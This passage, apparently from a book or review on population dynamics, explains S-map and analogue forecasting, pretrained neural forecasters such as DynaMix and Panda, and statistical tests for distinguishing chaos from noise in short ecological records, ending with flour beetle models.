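Simplex projection averages past outcomes, so it can never forecast anything higher or lower than what followed the chosen neighbours. Sugihara's S-map, which he published in 1994, avoids this by fitting a line. An S-map is a forecast from a linear regression refitted at each point, with similar past patterns weighted more heavily. The regression has the form

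x(t+1) = c₀ + c₁·x(t) + c₂·x(t−1) + … + c_E·x(t−E+1)

and uses every pattern in the library. A pattern at distance d from the present one has the weight exp(−θ·d/d̄), where d̄ is the average distance of all the library patterns from the present one. The forecaster finds the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared errors, puts the present pattern into the equation, and then repeats the whole calculation for the next forecast.

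The parameter θ sets how local the regression is. At θ = 0 all patterns count equally, so the S-map is a single ordinary linear model. At θ = 2, a pattern at the average distance has 14% of the weight of a perfect match, and at θ = 8 it has almost none.

For the insect counts, using a single count as each pattern keeps the arithmetic short. One straight line fitted to all twelve pairs of successive counts forecasts 92 for year 14, because a line cannot follow the hump of the logistic map. A line fitted to only the three nearest pairs (30 then 81, 29 then 79, 39 then 90) forecasts 84, the true value. An S-map with a large θ approximates this local line.

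### Choosing the settings on held-out data

The ecologist usually splits the record in half, using one half as the library and the other as the test. Simplex projection is used first, to choose the embedding dimension E. The ecologist tries values from 1 to perhaps 10 and keeps the one that forecasts the test half most accurately. With E fixed, the ecologist then tries a range of values of θ in the S-map. If some θ above zero gives clearly better forecasts than θ = 0, the rule changes with the state of the system, so the dynamics are nonlinear. Nonlinear dynamics need not be chaotic. For example, the logistic map with r = 3.2 settles into a cycle of two values.

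Picking the best of many settings on the test half makes the method look better than it is, since some settings will do well by luck. To measure forecast skill, the ecologist needs separate data that were not used to choose the setting, and short records seldom contain enough.

Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara (2008), in *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series*, showed how quickly the method weakens as records shrink. They simulated five competing species with chaotic dynamics and process noise. With 1,000 values per species, accuracy peaked at an embedding dimension of E = 4, and the S-map was clearly more accurate than the linear model. With only 15 values for the library and 15 to forecast, they could not identify the right embedding dimension, and the S-map's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

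They recovered most of what they had lost by putting the short series of the other four species on the same scale, joining them end to end, and using the result as the library. The reasoning, which goes back to Takens, is that if several species belong to one system and respond to it in similar ways, each series is a view of the same attractor and adds points to its reconstruction. With the pooled series, the nonlinear signal lasted until each series had shrunk to about 20 observations.

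Pooling can also create false signals. When Hsieh and colleagues mixed noisy sine waves with another kind of linear random series, the S-map indicated nonlinearity that neither kind had. Each kind of series was forecast best from its own patterns, so weighting similar patterns more heavily helped even though each rule was linear. When they used one kind as the library and the other as the test, the forecasts failed altogether, so the false signal vanished. An ecologist pooling several species of fish would need to run the same check.

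### Can pattern matching beat the correct equation?

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, reported that matching past patterns gave better forecasts than even a model with the correct equations. A mechanistic model is one whose equations represent known processes such as birth and predation. They simulated populations from four such models and gave the forecaster the correct equations but not the parameter values. They also used seven laboratory series of flour beetles.

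The logistic map had a growth rate r of 3.7. Random shocks changed the population by about 0.5% each generation, and the counts were off by about 20%. The forecaster used Markov chain Monte Carlo to fit the model to 50 generations, then forecast the next 50. This standard method explores parameter values at random and visits most often those that explain the data best. The method often settled on parameters far from the true ones, so the correct equations gave poor forecasts. Delay embedding gave the most accurate short-range forecasts, even when it used only one series from a system of several species.

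Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, traced the failure to the way chaos interacts with fitting. If a chaotic series has a standard deviation of σ, a model with the true parameters but a slightly wrong starting value soon drifts out of step with the data. Its errors then have a standard deviation of √2·σ, the same as between two unrelated series. A wrong model that stays constant at the average has errors of only σ. Minimizing errors over 50 generations therefore favors a stable population over the true chaotic one and attributes the remaining variation to counting error. In their re-creation of the test, the estimates of r were too low, in the range where the population is stable, and the estimates of counting error were too high.

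Their remedy was to cut the 50 generations into ten pieces of five and fit the model to all the pieces at once, with the same parameters but a separate unknown starting value for each piece. Over five generations, a chaotic model has little time to diverge from the data. Across 50 simulated data sets, the estimates of r were almost unbiased, and the forecasts were nearly as good as those from the true parameters. Short-term forecasts were also better than the model-free ones that Perretti and colleagues had published.

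So the 2013 result depended on the fitting method, at least for the logistic map. Hartig and Dormann did not test the other three models or the beetles, and only conjectured that the same remedy would work for them. They also compared their errors with published figures instead of running the model-free methods on their own data. More important for field ecologists, every forecast from the fitted model started from the true population size. A real forecaster would start from a count that was off by 20%, and by the horizon formula such an error spoils forecasts of this population after little more than one generation, even with perfect parameters.

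Perretti and colleagues also disputed that ecologists ever have the true model. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later comment on the dispute, separates this problem from that of unstable fitting. Cutting the record into pieces fixes the fitting, but it does not correct an equation that leaves out a predator. A forecaster can choose between the methods by testing both on the same held-out years. That test may not show one advantage of a mechanistic model, which is that, unlike a library of past patterns, it can forecast under conditions absent from the record, such as a new harvest rate.

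### Networks trained on many other systems

A library of patterns usually has to come from the system being forecast, and ecological records are short. Researchers have recently tried to overcome this limit by training neural networks in advance on many other systems. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the output matches a set of examples. After training, the forecaster gives the network a stretch of the new series, called the context, and the network continues the series without further tuning.

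Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, trained a network called DynaMix on about 600,000 simulated series from only 34 chaotic or cyclic systems. DynaMix has about 10,000 parameters and combines several small networks, each of which predicts the next state from the present one by a nearly linear rule. At every step, it compares the present state with all the states in the context and gives the closest ones the most weight. The weighted context and the present state determine how much each small network contributes. If the context is a single series, the forecaster can first turn it into patterns by delay embedding.

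Training a network on long chaotic forecasts normally fails, because the effect of a tiny change in its parameters grows exponentially over the forecast. Hemmer and Durstewitz dealt with this by resetting the network to the true state at set intervals during training. The intervals were long enough for the network to learn the system's long-term behaviour.

They then tested DynaMix on 54 other simulated systems, using 2,000 steps of context to forecast 10,000 steps. No method can match a chaotic series value by value for that long, so they compared the forecasts with the true series on the shape of the attractor and the mixture of fast and slow rhythms. DynaMix was better on both measures than the general-purpose forecasting networks they tried, including several versions of Chronos, which Amazon researchers trained on a large collection of real and artificial series. Ten steps ahead, DynaMix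 was about as accurate as the best of them.

The general-purpose networks tended to settle to a constant or keep repeating a piece of the context, which a chaotic system never does. Hemmer and Durstewitz gave three causes. Most of these networks forecast each variable separately, although the variables drive one another. Their training rewarded only short-range accuracy, and they tended to copy their input.

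Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, took the opposite approach to training data and used as many systems as possible. They started from 129 published chaotic systems and repeatedly picked two, altered their parameters slightly and let one drive the other. They kept the roughly 20,000 combinations that passed several tests for chaos. Panda is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 21 million parameters. It cuts the context into pieces of 16 time points and weighs how relevant the pieces are to each other, and does the same for the variables. They cited Takens's theorem as a reason for using pieces instead of single points, since several successive values carry information about unmeasured variables.

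Lai and colleagues designed Panda for accurate short-term forecasts and tested it on about 9,300 systems derived from 20 that they had kept out of training. Over 128 time points, it had smaller errors than Chronos, DynaMix and two larger networks. Hemmer and Durstewitz found DynaMix as good as any rival over ten steps. The two tests used different systems and forecast lengths, and neither was neutral, because Panda's training had included variants of the systems in the DynaMix test, and DynaMix's 34 training systems came from the same published collection that Lai and colleagues had started from.

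Neither network is an obvious tool for ecologists yet. DynaMix often needed only about 500 steps of context. That is short for a simulation sampled many times per cycle, but ten times as long as many records of annual counts.

### Copying the closest earlier pattern

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix piece by piece, checking each time that it still worked, until two parameters were left. The resulting rule, DynaBase, forecasts the next state as a blend of the present state, the most similar state in the context and the state that followed it. If the rule must reproduce the context exactly whenever the present state coincides with a state in it, one parameter remains:

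next state = successor + α·(present state − nearest past state)

With α = 0, the rule copies what followed the closest earlier pattern, which is the simplest form of analogue forecasting. With α = 1, it also carries over the gap between the current state and that earlier one. With α slightly above 1, the gap grows a little at each step, and the forecast stays bounded only if a different past state regularly becomes the nearest.

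Hemmer and colleagues proved that pure copying always ends in a repeating cycle, so it cannot produce chaos. Chaos is possible when α is above 1. On the same 54 simulated systems, DynaBase did as well as or better than networks with thousands or millions of parameters, both on long-term behaviour and over ten steps.

The best α depended on the fitting criterion. When they minimised the error one step ahead, α usually came out below 1 and the long forecasts were not chaotic. When they matched the shape of the attractor instead, α was typically 1.01, and the Lyapunov exponents of the forecasts agreed closely with the true ones (a correlation of about 0.90, against 0.18 for the other method). They also estimated α once on separate systems, obtaining 1.006, and this fixed value worked well on the test systems without any fitting. Most of the information in these forecasts must therefore come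 from the context. This is encouraging for simplex projection and the S-map, which have always relied on the context, but discouraging for anyone who hoped that training on other systems would replace a long record.

A gap that grows by 1% per step suits a series with many measurements per cycle, but annual counts behave differently. In the insect example, the nearest past pattern to (33, 90) is (30, 91), which led to 81. Copying forecasts 81, while α = 1 adds the gap of 3 and correctly forecasts 84. In the following year, the nearest past count to 84 is 81, which led to 60. Copying forecasts 60 and α = 1 forecasts 63, but the true count is 52. When insects are crowded, a larger population this year means a smaller one next year, so a rule that always keeps the sign of the gap shifts the forecast the wrong way. The S-map handles this because its regression estimates the local slope from the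 data.

### Long forecasts of a simulated food chain

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) tests Panda and Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos that can handle several variables together, on a simulated food chain much like Hastings and Powell's. When K, the largest population of the bottom species that the habitat can support, is below about 0.9998, the three populations fluctuate chaotically indefinitely. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while and then the top predator dies out.

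Panda forecast several cycles accurately, both below and above the threshold, but its long forecasts lost the shape of the attractor. Chronos-2 was less accurate from the start and also failed in long forecasts. Neither reliably forecast the predator's extinction. Zhai and colleagues showed these results as examples and did not count successes and failures over many runs. The extinction is also hard for a network to forecast from a short context, because the fluctuations before the collapse look much like those of a food chain that will persist.

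In their main experiment, they trained transformers on the food chain itself at three safe values of K, with K as an extra input, then raised K past the threshold. For comparison, they used reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network keeps fixed random connections and training adjusts only the final layer. In 1,000 trials of each type, the reservoir networks always forecast a collapse, on average at K = 0.9999, almost exactly the right place. The transformers forecast one in 38% of trials, and on average not until K reached 1.15.

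The failure is therefore specific to these transformers, not general to pattern-based forecasting. However, the reservoir networks needed 1,000 to 10,000 data points, at about 50 per cycle. For populations with a ten-year cycle, that would mean 200 to 2,000 years of exact counts of all three species, taken five times a year.

### Claims to forecast noisy chaos

Papers on neural networks often report forecasts of chaos that last for several Lyapunov times. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Yao and Jiang (2026) adapted a language model to forecast four simulated chaotic systems from only 30 time points, about one Lyapunov time. Its forecasts stayed within a set error limit for 4.6 Lyapunov times in Lorenz's model of fluid motion, 9.5 in another three-variable system and only 1.8 in an eight-variable system. Panda was nearly useless with so few time points.

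Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urged great care with such claims when the system is noisy. They ran Lorenz's model three times from the same starting point, with different random shocks each time. With 1% noise the runs soon separated, and with 10% noise forecasting beyond one Lyapunov time was hopeless. Better data or a better network could do little to improve the forecasts.

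One Lyapunov time is too strict as a general limit. Forecasts of the previous section's tent map still had clear skill after 3.5 Lyapunov times when shocks were small, but lost it within about two when shocks were ten times larger. The warning therefore fits systems with heavy noise, which probably include most wild populations.

Yao and Jiang's results don't contradict this, because their simulated systems had no process noise. They also trained their method separately on each system, using 30,000 points, or about 1,000 Lyapunov times. When they added random measurement errors, accuracy held up while the errors were small but fell clearly once their standard deviation rose above 0.01. Their method also tracked a real double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod, for longer than rival methods did. The laboratory pendulum was subject to friction and measurement error, but not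 to outside disturbances comparable to a hard winter.

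## Telling chaos from noise in short records

Chaos and noise limit forecasts in different ways, so forecasters want to know which one makes a population fluctuate irregularly. Ecologists borrowed their first tests from physicists, and each can give wrong results on a short, inaccurate record of a population that the weather keeps disturbing.

### Attractor plots and fractal dimension

Schaffer and Kot judged their delay-embedding plots by eye, and Hastings and colleagues showed how easily this can mislead. They simulated a century of monthly epidemic cases without chaos, using a fixed yearly cycle plus random noise in which each value was correlated with the one before. They smoothed the series as earlier researchers had smoothed the measles data, then plotted each value against the values three and six months earlier. The plot looked like a strange attractor, much like the one from a chaotic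 measles model. Telling the noisy cycle from the chaotic model would take more than two past values, and therefore a plot in at least four dimensions.

Schaffer, Kot and their colleagues also cut a slice through the plotted path and compared each crossing with the next. The measles data gave a pattern like the chaotic model's, while a regular cycle with added noise gave what Ellner called "mush". He noted that the comparison ruled out one kind of noisy cycle but left many others possible.

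The fractal dimension of an attractor is a numerical alternative to judging its shape by eye. Ecologists usually estimated a version called the correlation dimension. They formed patterns of E successive values and found the fraction F(r) of pairs of patterns that lay within a distance r of each other. Halving r halves F if the patterns lie along a curve and divides it by four if they lie on a surface. In general, F is proportional to r^D, where D is the dimension, so the slope of a plot of log F against log r gives an estimate of D. Patterns from pure noise fill whatever space they are in, so D keeps rising as E rises. If D levels off at a fractional value such as 1.26, the series may come from a strange attractor.

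The slope is meaningful only at small distances, where short records have almost no pairs. Fifty counts give 48 patterns of three values and 1,128 pairs. If the patterns were scattered at random, only about five of those pairs would lie within a tenth of the data's range of each other. Counting error also distorts the small distances, and Ellner warned that the usable stretch of the plot may vanish as E increases. The usual standard errors can be too small by orders of magnitude, because they treat the points on the plot as independent although all come from the same pairs. Ellner asked how an ecologist should interpret an estimate of 1.25, which might come from a rough measurement of a regular cycle (dimension 1) or from something else.

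Some kinds of noise also give a low dimension, however long the record. *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* describes random processes that do this when analysts apply the method naively. One example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random shock. Its path is a fractal of dimension 2, and most of its close pairs are close only because they are a few steps apart in time. The estimate then measures how jagged the path is and is not evidence of an attractor. Leaving out pairs that are close in time helps, but it also removes some of the few close pairs in a short record.

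### Why fading forecast skill does not prove chaos

In Sugihara and May's 1990 test, forecasts that become less accurate the further ahead they reach are a sign of chaos. The test works if the only alternative is a regular cycle with counting errors. But random shocks to the population itself also make long-range forecasts less accurate, because more shocks accumulate over a longer period.

Suppose that a population cycles regularly, except that the length of each cycle varies at random by about 10%. Forecasts gradually drift out of step with the population, and the correlation between forecast and outcome falls from 0.82 one cycle ahead to 0.67 after two cycles and 0.45 after four. Nothing in this system amplifies small differences, but its forecasts still get worse further ahead, which is the test's criterion for chaos. Hastings and colleagues raised the same objection to the conclusion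 about measles, because long-range forecasts of measles might fail through either chaos or accumulated shocks.

Even pure noise can pass the test if the analyst first takes differences between successive values, as Sugihara and May did. An unusually high value will probably be followed by a fall, so the next difference is partly predictable. The best forecast from the last two differences has a correlation of 0.58 with the outcome one step ahead and zero two steps ahead.

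Random fractal sequences, which are noise with fluctuations on all time scales, had been mistaken for chaos in other tests, especially when records were short. In *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, Tsonis and Elsner (1992) proposed telling the two apart by how forecast error grows with time, instead of merely checking that it grows. For a random walk, the typical error is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it doubles between one step and four, and again between four and sixteen. In a chaotic system, the error multiplies by roughly the same factor at every step. A plot of error against time is therefore a straight line for the random walk when both axes are logarithmic, and for the chaotic system when only the error axis is logarithmic.

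Making this distinction requires several forecast steps before all skill is gone. The tent map with shocks of 0.1 has only two such steps, and two points fit either kind of line. Kennel and colleagues found that chaotic errors may also lack a clear exponential phase. The errors of a population that returns to equilibrium do not follow a power law for long, because they level off.

Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, proposed an alternative to comparing distances. They trained reservoir networks to predict the change between the next two values of a series, given its values up to the present. They called a series chaotic if the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes exceeded 0.5. Seven simulated chaotic systems scored close to 1, and six kinds of noise scored below about 0.1.

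Ordinary noise scores so low because, if a series keeps a fraction a of its departure from the average each generation, the best possible score is a²(1 − a)/2, which never exceeds 0.074 when a is positive. But a can be negative. A population that follows the logistic map with r = 2.9 is stable, but after a small disturbance it overshoots its equilibrium by 90% of the departure each generation, so a is −0.9. If small random shocks keep disturbing it, the best score is 0.77, and it would count as chaotic under the criterion. A perfectly regular cycle would also score 1. The method is good at separating predictable from unpredictable change, but an ecologist would need another test to tell chaos from overshooting or cycling.

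### Surrogate data

Another approach compares the record with many surrogates, which are random series that share chosen properties with it. The analyst computes a statistic, such as a dimension or a forecast error, for the real series and each surrogate. If the real series has a more extreme value than all of 19 surrogates, the probability of that happening by chance is one in twenty.

The conclusion of a surrogate test depends on which properties the surrogates share with the data. Schaffer and colleagues compared the Lyapunov exponent of measles cases with exponents from the same cases in shuffled order. Shuffling destroys all order in time, so any disease with a yearly season could pass this test, whether or not it is chaotic. A stricter test uses surrogates with the same linear correlations as the data, so that only a nonlinear rule should stand out. Theiler and colleagues (1992), in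 *The method of surrogate data*, described detecting nonlinear structure in a series with stable statistical properties as a more modest goal than separating chaos from noise. Hastings and colleagues added that errors in estimating the properties to copy can make the test wrongly reject noise as an explanation.

Noise titration has a similar weakness. The analyst first checks whether a curved model predicts the series significantly better than a linear one. If so, the analyst adds increasing amounts of random noise until the advantage disappears, and takes the amount needed as a measure of how strong the chaos is. *Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum*, which applied the method to heartbeats, calls it sufficient proof of chaos. That claim seems unjustified, because a population with a stable equilibrium and large random shocks can also follow a curved rule,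 and the curved model would then predict better without any chaos.

### Lyapunov exponents from diverging neighbours

According to Hastings and colleagues, the Lyapunov exponent is better to estimate than the fractal dimension because it measures the sensitivity to initial conditions that defines chaos and still has a clear meaning when shocks disturb the system. The direct method estimates the exponent by finding two moments in the record when the population was in nearly the same state and measuring how fast the two stretches that follow diverge.

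The invented insect counts from the previous section show the method at its best. The count was 30 in year 3 and 29 in year 7.

| Years later | After year 3 | After year 7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 3 | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| 4 | 29 | 39 | 10 |
| 5 | 79 | 90 | 11 |
| 6 | 63 | 33 | 30 |

The gap grows thirtyfold in six years, which gives an exponent of (ln 30)/6, or 0.57. The long-run value for this rule is about 0.43, so a single pair gives a reasonable estimate.

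In the stable series with a = 0.5 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, two values that differ by 0.1 will typically differ by 1.4 a year later, because each received its own shock. The apparent exponent over that year is ln 14, or 2.6, although the true exponent is −0.69. Closer neighbours raise the apparent exponent further, because the shocks are then larger relative to the initial gap.

A single record never contains two copies of a population exposed to identical shocks, so the direct method cannot separate divergence caused by chaos from divergence caused by noise. Schaffer and colleagues applied a version of this method to childhood diseases, and Hastings and colleagues warned that process noise inflates its results.

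### Lyapunov exponents from fitted slopes

The Jacobian method avoids the problem by estimating the population's rule and then calculating what that rule does to a small gap. The analyst fits a model that forecasts the next value from the last E values, often an S-map. At each time t, the fitted model has a slope for each past value, meaning the change in the forecast per unit change in that value. With E = 2, let the slopes be c₁ for the latest value and c₂ for the one before it. If two copies of the population differ a little in both values, then

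next gap = c₁ · (latest gap) + c₂ · (previous gap)

The Jacobian J(t) is the matrix that carries out this step. Its first row holds the slopes c₁ and c₂, and its second row, 1 and 0, turns the latest gap into the previous one. Multiplying the matrices for successive times gives the growth of a gap over the whole record, so the exponent is

λ ≈ (1/T) · ln ‖J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(1)‖

where T is the number of steps and ‖ ‖ is the size of the matrix. Over many steps, the product soon becomes too large or too small for a computer. *Dynamics of an LPAA Model for Tribolium Growth*, a study of flour beetle models, gives the standard way round this, which is to divide the running product by its size after every multiplication and add up the logarithms of the sizes.

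With E = 1, the formula reduces to the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value. For the insect counts, the slope of the true rule is 0.76 at a count of 40 and −3.1 at 91. Averaging the logarithms over the first twelve counts gives 0.52. Shocks do not inflate this figure directly, because they enter the fit as errors around the curve and the calculation uses only the slopes.

In *Finding Chaos in Noisy Systems* (1992), Nychka, Ellner and colleagues fitted flexible curves and neural networks to time series. They applied the method to the Hudson's Bay Company's marten fur records from 1820 to 1900 and found little evidence of chaos involving only a few variables. In simulations the method worked well when there was little noise, but they thought chaos might be difficult to find when noise was a significant part of the system.

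Results also depend on the model. A model that is too simple cannot reproduce the system's rule, and one that is too flexible also fits the shocks, which changes its slopes. Hastings and colleagues reported good results in simulations with 20 to 50 counts for a fairly rigid kind of curve, but only for systems that depend on no more than three past values. More flexible fits needed 50 to 500 values.

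Observation error biases the estimated exponent downwards. Errors in the counts flatten a straight line fitted to forecast the next count from past ones. If the variance of the counting error is a quarter of the true variance, a line that uses one past value has 0.8 times its correct slope, and the estimated exponent falls by 0.22, which is enough to make a weakly chaotic population look stable.

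### Six methods on simulated records

Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, measured how often such tests are wrong. They simulated records from 37 models, some chaotic, some periodic and some random, with lengths and noise levels typical of ecology. On these records they tested the two ways of estimating Lyapunov exponents and four newer methods.

Permutation entropy uses only the order of neighbouring values. Three successive counts can fall in six possible orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. Pure noise produces all six equally often, which gives an entropy of 1, while a series that repeats a single order has an entropy of 0. The eleven triples in the insect record include only four of the orders and have an entropy of 0.75. The logistic map never falls twice in a row, so the steadily falling order is missing however long the record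 is. But noise also has a lower entropy when successive values resemble each other. *Evaluating Temporal Correlations in Time Series Using Permutation Entropy* therefore compares each series with noise that has similar correlations, but its test series had 16,384 points.

Recurrence quantification marks every pair of times at which the system was in nearly the same state. *Non-linear dynamics of United States streamflow dataset*, for example, marks the closest 10% of pairs. On a plot with one time on each axis, the marks form diagonal lines where similar states were followed by similar states. These lines are long for regular cycles, shorter for chaos and mostly absent for pure noise, though slowly changing noise can also produce short lines.

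The horizontal visibility method links two values if every value between them is lower than both, then examines how many links each value has. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito, 2020) presents the chaos decision tree, which was designed for noisy biological recordings and runs several tests in sequence. It indicated that heartbeats follow a random process, not a chaotic one, in both health and disease.

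| Method | Chaotic series missed | Other series wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 29% | 4% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% |
| Direct | 8% | 66% |
| Horizontal visibility | 62% | 10% |
| Chaos decision tree | 73% | 2% |

The direct method missed the fewest chaotic series, but only because it flagged most series of every kind as chaotic. The decision tree rarely flagged non-chaotic series as chaotic, but it missed nearly three quarters of the chaotic ones. Rogers and colleagues dropped both methods, along with horizontal visibility, because each had an error rate above 50%.

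The Jacobian method does well on the benchmark because it only has to get the sign of the exponent right. A precise value requires at least 10,000 time points, according to *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, a laboratory study that used the method.

### What a count of 34% implies

When Rogers and colleagues applied the Jacobian method to 172 records of wild populations, it flagged 58, or 34%. That is not an estimate of how many were chaotic, because the method misses some chaotic series and flags some others. If a share p of the series is chaotic, the method should flag 71% of that share and 4% of the rest:

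0.71p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.337

This gives p = 0.44, or about 76 of the 172 series.

| | Chaotic | Not chaotic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 92 | 114 |
| Total | 76 | 96 | 172 |

Based on these figures, the raw count understates the number of chaotic series, and 54 of the 58 flagged series are chaotic. A count of 34% from the direct method would not be evidence of chaos, because that method should flag 66% of series even if none were chaotic.

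The correction depends on error rates measured in simulations, and Rogers and colleagues warned that nobody knows how well those simulations represent real ecosystems. If the Jacobian method wrongly flagged 20% of the non-chaotic wild records as chaotic, instead of 4%, the same count would imply that 27% of the populations were chaotic. If it wrongly flagged 34%, the count could be explained without any chaotic populations. If the method missed more chaotic series than it did in the simulations, the estimate could only rise.

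The reliability of a single result depends on how common chaos is. If 44% of populations are chaotic, a population the method flags as chaotic has a 93% chance of actually being chaotic. If only 5% are, the chance is about 48%, even though the method is just as accurate.

### Which exponent should count?

Dennis and colleagues object that noise alone can make an exponent positive, and this applies to the Jacobian method because it averages slopes over the states that the population visited. An alternative is to run the fitted rule without noise until it settles and average the slopes there. The two methods can give exponents with different signs.

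Dennis and colleagues found a real case in laboratory cultures of flour beetles, whose adults eat pupae. They adjusted the number of new adults to mimic seven rates of this cannibalism, with three cultures at each rate. At one rate, the fitted model settled into a cycle of three two-week steps, with two low counts of larvae and then a very high one. To check the result, they simulated the experiment 2,000 times, refitting the model each time, and always got a three-step cycle. The noise-free exponent lay between −0.101 and −0.080 with 95% confidence, which indicates a stable cycle, but the exponent with noise lay between 0.013 and 0.025.

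This population is chaotic by the definition in the 1993 review. Dennis and colleagues thought few ecologists would want to call it that, since the beetles were visibly following a cycle with some noise. They proposed keeping the word "chaotic" for the underlying rule and reporting both exponents with confidence intervals, which earlier studies of wild populations had not done.

They are right about the word, at least for anyone who wants to know why a population fluctuates, but the disagreement matters little for forecasting these beetles. With an exponent of 0.02, an error takes about 35 steps, or sixteen months, to double, so new shocks would limit forecasts much more than the growth of old errors.

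The noise-free exponent has its own practical drawback, because tiny changes in a rule can reverse its sign. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.82 but has a stable three-step cycle at r = 3.83, and no field record could be used to estimate a growth rate that precisely. The exponent with noise averages over many states and usually changes more smoothly, so it is easier to estimate from a short record, even when it measures something slightly different.

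### Can counts establish a curved rule at all?

A linear rule cannot produce chaos, so a case for chaos requires evidence that the rule is nonlinear. Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, asked how many population counts are needed to provide that evidence under nearly ideal conditions. He simulated cells growing in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrient and outflow of liquid. The population grew logistically towards a stable level, and the only noise came from the chance timing of individual births and deaths. He took up to 400 exact counts.

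He compared the true model with two rivals, one linear in the number of cells and the other, the Gompertz model, linear in its logarithm. Both had the same equilibrium as the true model and returned to it at the same rate. He chose among them using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a model for making the data probable and penalise it for each extra parameter. The true model had one more parameter than either rival. AIC therefore favours it only if the data are more than e (about 2.7) times as probable under the true model as under a rival. With 400 counts, BIC requires them to be more than 20 times as probable.

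With an average of about 32 cells, the criteria took 70 to 80 counts to reject the model that was linear in cell numbers. They never decisively rejected the Gompertz model, although it implies that growth per cell rises without limit as the population shrinks toward zero. With an average of 70 cells, they rejected the Gompertz model after 50 to 60 counts, because it predicted about twice the true variance. The model linear in cell numbers had the right mean and variance, and evidence against it came mainly from clusters of unusually low counts, which happened to occur after about 155 and 270 counts. Such low counts would be even rarer in a larger population. The longest classical records of laboratory insects have only a few hundred counts.

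These thresholds come from one simulated run for each population size, and Lindström noted that another run might give quite different ones. His cells were also a hard case, because a stable population stays near its equilibrium, where any smooth curve looks straight. A chaotic population ranges over much more of the curve, so the twelve pairs of insect counts, for example, are enough to reveal the hump in their rule. The difficulty is therefore greatest for populations that are not chaotic anyway. But when a test selects a straight line for a large, steady population, the ecologist learns very little about the rule the population would follow if something drove its numbers down.

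## Chaos in laboratory populations

Ecologists cannot rerun the years in a field record to check a finding of chaos. In a laboratory, they can count every animal, keep several copies of the same population and deliberately change one rate. If a model predicts a steady population at one rate, a cycle at another and chaos at a third, an experiment is much less likely to produce all three in the predicted order by chance than one short series is to give a positive Lyapunov exponent by chance. In 1993 Hastings and colleagues described experimental work of this kind as "just beginning".

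But feeding schedules and evolution can distort the results, as the 1993 review warned, and the animals are not exposed to weather and cannot leave. The best-known early case had several of these problems.

### Nicholson's blowflies

In the 1950s the Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept sheep blowflies in cages. In his most famous experiment the larvae had unlimited food, but the adults got only a small daily ration of liver, whose protein the females needed to make eggs. The number of adults swung between almost none and several thousand, with a peak every five or six weeks. When the cage was crowded, hardly any female got enough protein to lay. About two weeks later few new adults emerged, and numbers kept falling until the survivors had enough liver to breed again.

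The 1976 survey of insects classified these flies as chaotic. Its equation treats generations as separate, although those of Nicholson's flies overlapped, and it leaves out the two-week delay. In 1980 Gurney, Nisbet and a colleague put the delay into an equation and got a regular cycle of about the right length. The same equation becomes chaotic if the flies lay eggs fast enough, so whether it predicts a cycle or chaos depends on the estimated rates. The swings became less regular later in the experiment, but the flies had probably evolved by then, so chaos, chance or a change in the rule governing the population could each explain this.

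### A model of cannibal beetles

The flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* lives its whole life in flour and eats its own young. It later supplied the laboratory data for the 2013 dispute over forecasting methods. A team of American biologists and mathematicians described its numbers with three equations, in which one time step is two weeks:

L(t+1) = b·A(t)·exp(−u·L(t) − v·A(t))

P(t+1) = (1 − m)·L(t)

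A(t+1) = P(t)·exp(−w·A(t)) + (1 − d)·A(t)

L is the number of feeding larvae, P the number of insects between the larval and mature adult stages (mostly pupae), and A the number of mature adults. In each step, each adult produces b potential larvae, a fraction m of larvae die of causes other than cannibalism, and a fraction d of adults die. The other three parameters set the rates of cannibalism: u for larvae eating eggs, v for adults eating eggs, and w for adults eating pupae. For example, the factor exp(−w·A) is the chance that a pupa avoids being eaten by adults for two weeks.

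*Estimating Chaos and Complex Dynamics in an Insect Population* (Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues, 2001) estimates b at 10.45, m at 0.20, u at 0.0173 and v at 0.0131. At those rates, either 40 larvae or 53 adults eat half the eggs in a bottle within two weeks.

The next table shows the model run from 250 larvae, 5 pupae and 100 adults, the numbers the team started its cultures with. The run uses d = 0.96 and w = 0.35, values at which the model is chaotic.

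| Week | Larvae | Pupae | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 4 |
| 4 | 37 | 3 | 49 |
| 6 | 142 | 30 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 114 | 15 |
| 10 | 125 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 14 | 10 | 1 | 72 |

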